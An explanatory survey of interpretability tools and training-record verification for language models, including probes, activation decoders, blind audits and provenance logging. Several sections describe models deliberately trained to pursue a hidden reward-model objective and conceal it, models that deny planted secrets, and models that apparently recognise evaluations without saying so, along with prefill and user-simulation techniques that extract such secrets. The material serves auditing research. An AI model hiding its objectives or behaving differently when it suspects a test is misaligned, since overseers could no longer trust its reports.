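As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. Unlike the weights, activations change with the text. A researcher who can see them has evidence that questioning the model can't provide, but has to work out what the numbers represent.

The oldest of the common tools is the linear probe. To find out whether a model registers kidney failure, a researcher could have it read several thousand patient notes, record the activations *z*, and label each note by whether the patient's kidneys were failing. The researcher then fits a simple formula:

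score = *w* · *z* + *b*

A probe takes a model's activations and outputs a single score for one property. If the score predicts the labels on new notes, the activations contain information about that property. The researcher has to choose the property in advance and have labels for it, so a probe will not reveal properties that the researcher didn't think to look for.

A working probe is also weak evidence that the model uses the information. Li and colleagues point out that counts of which words appear together already contain a rough map of geography and social structure, so a probe may find in a network a pattern that was already in its training data. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) separates three findings: a researcher can recover a location from the activations, the system relies on that location to tell places apart, and the system uses spatial relations to work out routes. A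 probe alone supports only the first. To test for use, researchers change the activations along the direction *w* and see whether the output changes as it should. In the clinical study by Basu and colleagues, models often failed to act on hazards that were detectable in their activations.

A sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose a property in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

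*z* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction called a feature, and each *a* measures how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes nearly all the *a*'s to zero, so the autoencoder turns an activation into a short list of active features. A person or another model has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and the name may be wrong or too broad. The dictionary can also lack a concept that was rare in the texts the autoencoder learned from. As with a probe, an active feature shows that something is present, but researchers still have to intervene to find out whether it affects the answer.

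### Decoders that answer in words

Since late 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations directly. The Activation Oracle that Karvonen and colleagues built is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. It receives activations and a question in plain language, and replies in plain language. The activations enter at placeholder positions in the prompt. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at that position and *v* is the one to interpret, the oracle continues from

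*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

which adds *v* after scaling it to the same length as *h*. Training used about a million examples, such as questions about a model's hidden instructions, or the task of predicting the words just before or after a passage from its activations alone. For a model with 70 billion weights it took 90 hours of work on one advanced chip.

The next tests used models that the oracle had not seen in training. Some of these models hinted at a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that followed a coded instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. It also recovered facts about the invented people from the activations produced by their names alone, but its accuracy was only about 14% on openly available models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle was not trained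 to express doubt, so it often answered confidently when it was guessing.

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix this and other faults. An oracle can invent details, give an answer too vague to be wrong, or reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone who read the text could. Using better training questions and activations from several layers raised the overall score from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero is chance. A simpler method was to ask for the secret word ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. Single replies were right 46.6% of the time and accepted answers 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. An auditor can therefore get fairly reliable answers from an oracle this way, but will get none in about four cases out of five.

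However, an oracle's failure to report something is not evidence that the model lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The wording of the question can also affect the oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use, and presents the two options in both orders in case the oracle is biased toward the one it read last.

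Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewarded the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

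Because the descriptions aren't answers to a specific question, they can reveal things nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This clue led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

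The method also gives some idea of how often a model recognises a test without saying so. The team read activations at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcripts with any sign of awareness of being tested. The share exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in its written output. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also showed signs of awareness, and both were about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the share. The share can't be used as a probability in the calculation for the 3,000 trials, because the choice of 50 points is arbitrary. The method also found less awareness on a blackmail test than the model openly expressed.

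Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt the activation, and pushed the model's own activation in that direction. The rhyme changed about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while hidden instructions offered a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common.

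Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the statements produced for Opus 4.6 about a text's general theme were plausible, compared with 24% of those about details. The paper also describes an autoencoder for a small model whose training started from deliberately false descriptions. This autoencoder captured 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for one that started normally, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normally trained version's statements were plausible, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem for larger models. But it shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring words and checking them by other means.

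### Blind tests on models with planted secrets

Nobody can check claims about what an ordinary model is hiding against a known answer. Researchers therefore plant a secret in a model and ask people or programs that haven't been told the secret to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models whether or not that helped the user. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing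 so.

Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Because there were so few teams, and none had the weights without the data or the data without the weights, we can't tell from the game which kind of access mattered more.

In later experiments on the same model, Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about the invented study but failed with one that was not, which suggested that success depended on the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents a natural language autoencoder trained only on general text. These agents could find the objective without access to the training data, though the autoencoder started as a copy of the model they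 were investigating.

Auditors can miss evidence by looking in the wrong place. The natural language autoencoder revealed the link to reward models when applied to a layer just before the middle of the network, but not when applied to one two-thirds of the way through. Agents that could search only the pre-training text found the Oxford documents almost immediately, while those with the whole training record did worse because they expected the cause to lie in post-training and mostly searched there.

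In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted simpler secrets in three families of models. One knew a secret word, another obeyed a coded instruction, and the third had learned the user's gender. All of them denied it when asked. The best methods used the model's text rather than its internal workings. In one, the tester writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message, a role in which its training in secrecy may not apply. With these methods, a small auditing model succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. Every method did poorly on the secret word.

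Reading activations helped less, because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may be missing from the activations at that moment. Reading them works better while the model is doing something that requires the secret. Cywiński and colleagues also corrected an earlier draft in which reading activations had seemed to work much better for the secret word. The training data for that draft was so narrow that it left obvious traces, and the effect shrank once they mixed in unrelated conversations.

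AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and each time made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
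|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received milder training against disclosure. On models with stronger training against disclosure, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On these models, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

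The averages hide large differences between behaviours. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone revealed the scepticism in one of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in eight and an Activation Oracle in 14. Other models praised everything Anthropic's researchers wrote but treated other people normally. No internal tool revealed this, but letting the models write user messages did in 29 of 32 runs, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

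An auditor of a real product would have a harder task. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the results do not show how often the agent would report a problem in a harmless one. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, which is generous. Several of the successful methods require access that ordinary customers lack, since a chat window does not let the user write the start of the model's reply. However, the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and newer models are more capable, so a better investigator might do more with the same tools.

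### Knowledge that people lack

In all these experiments, somebody already knew the secret. A model might also have learned something that no person knows, in which case nobody has a correct answer to check against. Researchers can study this problem in chess, because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself without seeing human games.

Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior alternatives, and searched for a direction in the activations that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept. They kept a candidate only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that it was new to people.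 They also required that a weaker version of the network could learn the concept, which they tested by training it on positions that illustrated the concept and checking whether it then chose better moves in other positions.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions. All four did better the second time. Some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual positions, and four players are too few to show how much. But the study suggests that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman system has discovered on its own.

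The grandmasters learned from examples, not definitions. The directions had no names, and a sentence such as "give up space to restrict the other side's pieces" may describe one only loosely. The answer to "what does the model know?" might therefore have to be a set of demonstrations that an expert can study and apply to new cases. Wu similarly distinguishes using a map from being able to make one. A grandmaster who can apply AlphaZero's concept has learned something real, but not how to discover the next concept.

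Chess moves are also easier to check than answers in most fields. If the players doubt one of AlphaZero's moves, they can play the position out and see who wins. A hospital cannot try two doses on the same patient and compare the results.

### What the model believes and what a person would believe

A decoder trained on human answers may learn to give the answers a human would give. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the forecast video would look normal, but the predictor's activations could register that the diamond was gone. They ask how to train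 a model "to report its latent knowledge of off-screen events".

The obvious method is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases where they are sure of them. Two very different reporters would do equally well. One translates what the predictor has registered. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that. Let *T*(*z*) be the answer of the translator for activations *z*, and *H*(*z*) the answer of the human imitator. On every training example,

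*T*(*z*) = *H*(*z*) = the human label

so both have the same training error, and nothing in the data favours the translator. They part only where people are mistaken, which is where the answer is most valuable. More examples of the same kind do not help. Better-informed labellers do, but only up to the point where they too can be fooled.

The dosing assistant could have the same problem. Suppose it has detected a sign in patients' records that a standard dose will be toxic, and doctors have not noticed that sign. A reporter trained on doctors' judgements might accurately report the danger the assistant detected, or it might report that the dose is safe because a doctor would say so.

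Several proposals try to penalise the imitator. *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that connects the problem to philosophy, considers asking the reporter how its answers would change if some fact were different, and altering the predictor to match. An imitator with a fixed picture of the scene would fail this test. But a reporter could record each requested change somewhere in the predictor, read the record back, and feed it into its model of a human. Its answers would be consistent but would still ignore what the predictor knew. The essay points out that this reporter would look in the same place whatever the question, which an inspector might notice.

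The essay also uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition of knowledge. Under this definition, someone knows a fact if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. For a reporter, the last two conditions amount to a strong correlation between the fact and the report. Researchers can measure that correlation only where they know the facts, and it may not hold after release.

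Today's decoders still have this problem. An Activation Oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already have. It can report planted secrets that are absent from the text it is given, but those secrets were words, instructions and simple facts that a person could state. A natural language autoencoder relies less on human answers, since its main training rewards only reconstruction. But it starts from another model's summaries of ordinary text, and in the experiment with false descriptions, the starting point continued to shape its statements long afterwards.

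A direct test would need cases where the people supplying the labels are wrong, the model's activations contain the right answer, and a later measurement shows what that answer is. Hospital records could provide some. Researchers could train a reporter on doctors' predictions of whether a dose would be safe, then examine the patients whose blood tests showed the doctors were wrong. A reporter that translates what the model knows would agree with the blood tests more often than the doctors did, while one that imitates the doctors would repeat their mistakes.

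## Keeping and checking a record of training

Probing or questioning a model means working backwards from the finished product. A developer with good records could also show how it made the model, which would make some questions much easier to answer. For example, if a hospital wants to know whether its assistant could have learned the current fluorouracil label in training, the contents and dates of the training data may answer this without any probing.

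### What a full record would hold

*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers should save about their data. The list includes the source, who collected the data and when, the rules for including or excluding examples, every cleaning step, and who labelled the examples. For data that another model generated, it also includes the prompt and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

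For a large language model, the record should also give the name and version of any teacher model, meaning a model whose outputs the new one learned to imitate, because the new model can learn the teacher's mistakes. It should include the tasks used for training by reward and the code that graded them. If a grader gave full marks to any dose within a factor of two of the reference, that rule might explain much of the dosing assistant's behavior. The record should also include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, and all later updates.

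In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a single dated log that records both technical events and the human approvals and exceptions that went with them.

| Stage | Technical events to log | Decisions to log |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Data sources, licences, filters, dataset versions, training settings, test results | Who approved the run, allowed exceptions for a data source, and decided on release |
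| Choosing a base model | Exact version, where it came from, licence terms | Who is responsible, and which uses are excluded |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuning data, human ratings, reward models, prompts, reference documents, test results | Who judged the system ready, for what use and on what conditions |
| Deployment | Version and settings live at each site, including filters and tools | Who approved the launch, and who can reverse it |
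| Operation | Amount of use, repeated checks, signs of drift, incidents | Who investigated, what they decided, and why an update followed |

One of their imagined cases is an assistant that drafts notes after a patient's visit. Months after the assistant's launch, a hospital notices that follow-up of abnormal test results has been late. With the log, reviewers could see which version was running and whether someone had changed its instructions shortly before the delays began. They would still have to read the patients' charts to look for the cause, because a log gives only the order of events.

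To make tampering visible, each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from the content. Any change to the content gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other content with the same one. If *e*ᵢ is an entry and *H* the hash formula, the fingerprint is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, someone who alters an old entry must recompute every later fingerprint. A company that controls the whole log could do that, so it has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider from time to time. The chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded. Ojewale and colleagues at Brown University wrote a small open-source library as a proof of concept. They showed that logging adds little overhead to ordinary fine-tuning, but they have not tried the library on a frontier training run or with real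 auditors.

### What happens to a user's correction

A record that stopped at release would miss much of what shapes the next model. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, follow one correction through a customer-support system. A worker rejects the assistant's reply and writes a better one, which grants a customer an exception for hardship. The correction then passes through four forms:

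1. The system logs both replies, with the worker's name.
2. A quality team turns the new reply into an approved example, which the assistant can look up. The two replies also become a preference pair, a training example that marks one answer as better than the other.
3. The company uses such pairs to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model.
4. The adapter becomes part of a successor assistant, or a later model learns from the successor's outputs.

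The company can find and delete a worker's correction while it is only in the log. Once an adapter has been trained on it, the company can delete the whole adapter but not that worker's contribution alone. A later model may still show the correction's effect without containing its text, and deleting the original would then not change that model. A pharmacist's mistaken correction to a dose could spread the same way, so each step needs an entry that points back to the one before.

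Ekelhart and colleagues assembled this path from research on the separate steps and did not trace a real correction through a product. But they cite a study of more than 5,000 support workers, in which an assistant trained on successful workers' conversations raised productivity by 15% on average. Know-how evidently passes from some people's work into a shared system. It is harder to find out which examples caused a particular trait.

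### What developers publish now

In the European Union, a company that offers a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the form a "common minimal baseline". The duty began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. WilmerHale adds that the Commission will not audit the content itself but can act on complaints.

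OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2, 2026) is seven pages long and shows how much a reader can learn from a real filing.

| Question | What the filing gives |
|---|---|
| How much text did OpenAI use? | More than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the top band on the form |
| Which public datasets? | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with no version; the rest only by general type |
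| Which websites did OpenAI crawl? | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources |
| Which models generated training data? | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and outside models |
| Did users' conversations go in? | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs |
| What did training reward? | Nothing |

The form's instructions, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, call for a list of the top 10% of domain names, but OpenAI named none. A hospital reading the summary could learn that the data included "reference materials" and that collection ran to August 2026, but not whether those materials included any dosing guideline. OpenAI also uses the same summary for all later releases of the model, so a reader could not tell what an update had added.

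Even the dates are hard to interpret. The EU filing dates the start of crawling to about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* dates the start of data collection to about 2018. The two dates may refer to different things, such as the age of the pages and the year OpenAI obtained them, but neither document explains the gap.

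Other leading companies are about as vague. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, grades the EU summaries. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. Makers of open models did far better, and the French company Pleias received top marks in both. The grades depend on AIAL's own reading of the law, and a developer that trains on openly licensed text has less reason to hide what it used. Still, the high marks show that a detailed summary is possible. AIAL also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

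Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. OpenAI published a single summary for all its systems, in fewer than 300 words.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to block the law temporarily in March 2026, finding that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI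 companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). Meanwhile, the duty remains in force. The think tank LawAI warns that if xAI's arguments succeed, they could also undermine other transparency laws.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose about data, computing, use and effects. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes in the questions and the companies covered. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

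### How an outsider could verify a record

A published list of training data may be wrong. In a copyright case, Meta told a court that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge called that "rather fanciful" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). The judge could only go by what seemed likely, and a better check would connect the list to the model's weights.

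For a very simple model, anyone can check the training record by repeating the training. Vonderhaar and colleagues saved the data and cleaning steps behind a straight-line fit, followed the record in Excel, and got the same line. Repeating the whole training of a large language model would be far more expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check parts of it.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a single fingerprint of its training documents, before anyone knows what an inspector will ask. To make it, the developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash represents the entire collection. It can later prove that a given document was in the collection by revealing about 30 hashes, even if there are a billion documents. Proving that a document was absent is harder, because changing even a comma produces a different hash, so a search for the exact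 text would miss a near copy.

A commitment fixes the data but does not prove that the model learned from it. For that, the developer also commits to its code, its settings and a series of checkpoints. An inspector picks a stretch of training, starts from the checkpoint *W*ₖ₋₁, trains on the declared data *D*ₖ, and compares the result *W*′ₖ with the checkpoint the developer saved:

‖*W*′ₖ − *W*ₖ‖ ≤ ε

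The tolerance ε is necessary because different chips round numbers differently, and the small differences build up.

Suppose the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints and the inspector repeats ten of the stretches of training between them, using 1% of the original computing. If a fraction *f* of the stretches is false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰. That is 89% if a fifth of the stretches are false, but only 1% if a single stretch is. At two bytes per weight, storing 1,000 checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights takes two petabytes, not counting the other numbers needed to resume training.

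Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave the name "proof of training data" to any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. They added two checks to the repeated stretches. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, so it cannot try many seeds and choose a convenient one, or pass off an already trained model as a random starting point. The other relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen, an advantage that fades as training goes on. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the verifier computes

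*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen text − error on *d*

*M* should jump between the checkpoints before and after a given stretch of training if the developer really used *d* in that stretch, but not if the developer only pretended to. To check this, the verifier only has to run the model on the text, which takes about a third as much computing as training on it. Testing 1% of the documents at two checkpoints each would therefore take less than 1% of the computing used in the original run.

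In experiments on small language models, these checks detected a wide range of forgeries, including every attack then known against an earlier scheme. They are weakest against small additions to the training data. A verifier cannot test a document it has never received, and a few undeclared documents may change the weights by less than ε. This is a serious gap if the aim is to rule out a backdoor. Even an accurate record may list poisoned documents that nobody recognised as poisoned. The verifier must also see the data and the checkpoints, which are what developers most want to protect.

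Later work narrowed some of these gaps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer compute more precisely than necessary and record how it rounded borderline values. Other types of chip could then reproduce the training exactly, which removes the need for a tolerance. They showed this for a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million weights. Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier confirm that a computation was correct without seeing its inputs. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this for training, but it took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network of 10 million weights, and frontier models are many thousands of times larger.

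All of this verifies one particular set of weights. The hospital still needs to know that the assistant it uses runs on those weights. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that let outsiders verify that the model it had tested for safety was the one it deployed.

### When the record supports a claim about what a model knows

A verified record would be most useful for claims that a model lacks some knowledge, since tests are weak evidence of absence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models whose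 developers had added safeguards after training.

The training history supports the claim well here because the researchers controlled all the data, could compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, and had removed specialised facts that a model is unlikely to work out from the rest. But the claim covers only what the weights contain. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might look it up.

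A general skill such as hacking is probably harder to remove by filtering training data, because it draws on ordinary programming, which developers want to keep. A model that understands how software works can often find ways to break it, even if it was never trained on a description of a cyberattack.

A developer's statement that it removed the cyberattack data can therefore be true and still be a poor guide to what the model can do. A filtering record is good evidence that a model lacks knowledge when that knowledge consists of particular facts, someone has measured how much the filter missed, and no tool or later training puts the facts back. To find out whether a model has a general skill, the developer still has to test it.

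### Trade secrets, privacy and copyright

xAI's complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company later argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. There is something to this. A rival could copy a good mixture of data, or a good set of reward tasks, for much less than it cost to discover. California replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secrets (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

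The secrecy argument is much weaker against confidential inspection than against publication. An inspector can repeat part of the training at the developer's own site and publish only whether the result matched the record. Society then has to trust the inspector, but it no longer depends on the developer's word alone. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement between companies, in which a developer publishes a signed reference to a log entry, with hashes and a short summary, but keeps the entry private.

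Privacy is a better reason not to publish the data itself, which may contain medical details, addresses or private conversations. Publishing hashes instead protects privacy only partly, because someone who suspects that a short record exists can hash their guess and see whether it matches. The developer should therefore add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Access to the logs also needs limits, and Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording every inspection of them.

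Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that this information often does not exist and that nobody could realistically obtain it. A web page rarely includes a reliable statement of who owns each picture and paragraph. This is a good argument against requiring a complete list of owners, but a developer could still search its data for a work that an owner submits. OpenAI's copyright counsel has opposed a duty to tell owners what such a search finds (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025)). Companies facing copyright lawsuits have an obvious reason to avoid creating this evidence, whether or not the search is difficult.

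### Records that nobody can read

A developer could keep all its records and still leave later investigators unable to use them. *The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) is named after the knotted cords on which the Inca kept records. Many cords survive, but the people who knew how to read them are gone. Tallam argues that AI logs could also become impossible to interpret, because their meaning depends on routines and shared assumptions that nobody wrote down.

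Tallam separates missing, ambiguous and unreadable evidence. Suppose a hospital investigates an overdose two years after it happened. Evidence is missing if the log doesn't include the assistant's version, and ambiguous if an entry fits two versions. It is unreadable if every entry is there, including the drug label that the system retrieved, but no one can tell whether the assistant used the label. Tallam would count a record as readable only if an outsider could work out, without asking the people who were there, who made the request, under whose authority, what information the system could reach and what it used, which versions ran, and what resulted.

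Tallam's argument is conceptual, and he does not measure how quickly records become unreadable, but training records seem just as likely to become so. A dataset called "medical_clean_v7" is of little use once the engineer who decided what counted as clean has left, and old training code may not run on new chips. A developer could find such problems before release by asking an engineer who did not work on the model to rebuild one dataset and repeat one stretch of training from the record without help.

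## Tracing a trait back to what caused it

Suppose a hospital's dosing assistant keeps recommending too much cefepime, and its developer has a complete, readable record of the model's training. Thousands of pages in the data mention the drug, and some give wrong doses. The developer still can't tell from the record which of those pages, if any, caused the fault. The error may instead have come from a reward that favoured confident answers. To explain how the model learned something, an investigator has to find out how the model would have differed without a particular piece of data or reward.

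It is fairly easy to test whether a document influenced an answer if the assistant looked it up while answering. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) removed retrieved documents one at a time and generated the answer again, which takes about 11 runs for ten documents. In one example, a document that the model cited had little effect on its answer, while seven that it didn't cite changed the answer. The number seven means little, because the threshold is designed to count roughly half the documents as influential, but the example still shows that a citation is poor evidence of influence. Testing a training document in the same way requires training the model again without it.

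### Estimating the effect of one example

Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output or trait. The basic definition is called leave-one-out. Let *f* be a measurement of the trained model, such as the dose it recommends for a standard patient or its error on a test question. The effect of removing example *i* is

effect(*i*) = *f*(trained without *i*) − *f*(trained on everything)

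Measuring a training example's effect directly takes a lot of computation, even for a small model. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data can differ by more than the effect of removing one example. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of 50 examples on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. This took 2,550 training runs: one with all the data and 50 that each left out a different example, all repeated with 50 different random seeds.

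The influence function estimates the effect without retraining. It gives each example a strength, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it is not. It then works out how *f* changes when the strength moves slightly away from 1, and assumes that the change continues in a straight line down to 0. If training ends at the single lowest point of the total error, the estimate is

effect(*i*) ≈ ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*ᵢ

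Here *L*ᵢ is the model's error on example *i*, and its gradient, ∇*L*ᵢ, lists how that error would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the total error, or how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇*L*ᵢ by the inverse of *H* gives how far the weights would move if the model were trained without the example, and ∇*f* converts that movement into a change in *f*.

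Suppose a model has a single weight θ and recommends θ grams a day to everyone. A developer trains it on four notes giving doses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 grams, and the error on each note is ½(θ − dose)². Training sets θ to the average dose, 2 grams. Without the last note, θ would be 1 gram, so the true effect of removing that note is −1 gram.

For the estimate, *f* is θ itself, so ∇*f* = 1. The gradient for the last note is 2 − 5 = −3. Each note adds 1 to the curvature, so *H* = 4, and the estimate is −3/4, or −0.75. This has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because the formula uses the curvature from all four notes, and removing the last note lowers it to 3. With 100 notes, the estimate would be only 1% too small.

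### How well the estimates predict retraining

The formula's main assumption fails for large networks, because their total error has no single lowest point and training usually stops before reaching any minimum. The Hessian is also far too large to compute in full, so older methods approximate it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates the exact slope by working backwards through a training run. Starting from the last step, it calculates how much the final measurement depended on the model's state before that step and on each example used in the step, then repeats this for the step before.

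To test such methods, researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model, and compare the changes in error that a method predicts with the real ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the method put all the changes in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on 400 retrained copies of GPT-2.

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
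|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC also reached 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, when Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the fine-tuning data. Two older methods did no better than guessing on the same test. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, because its straight-line approximation fits less well further from the starting point.

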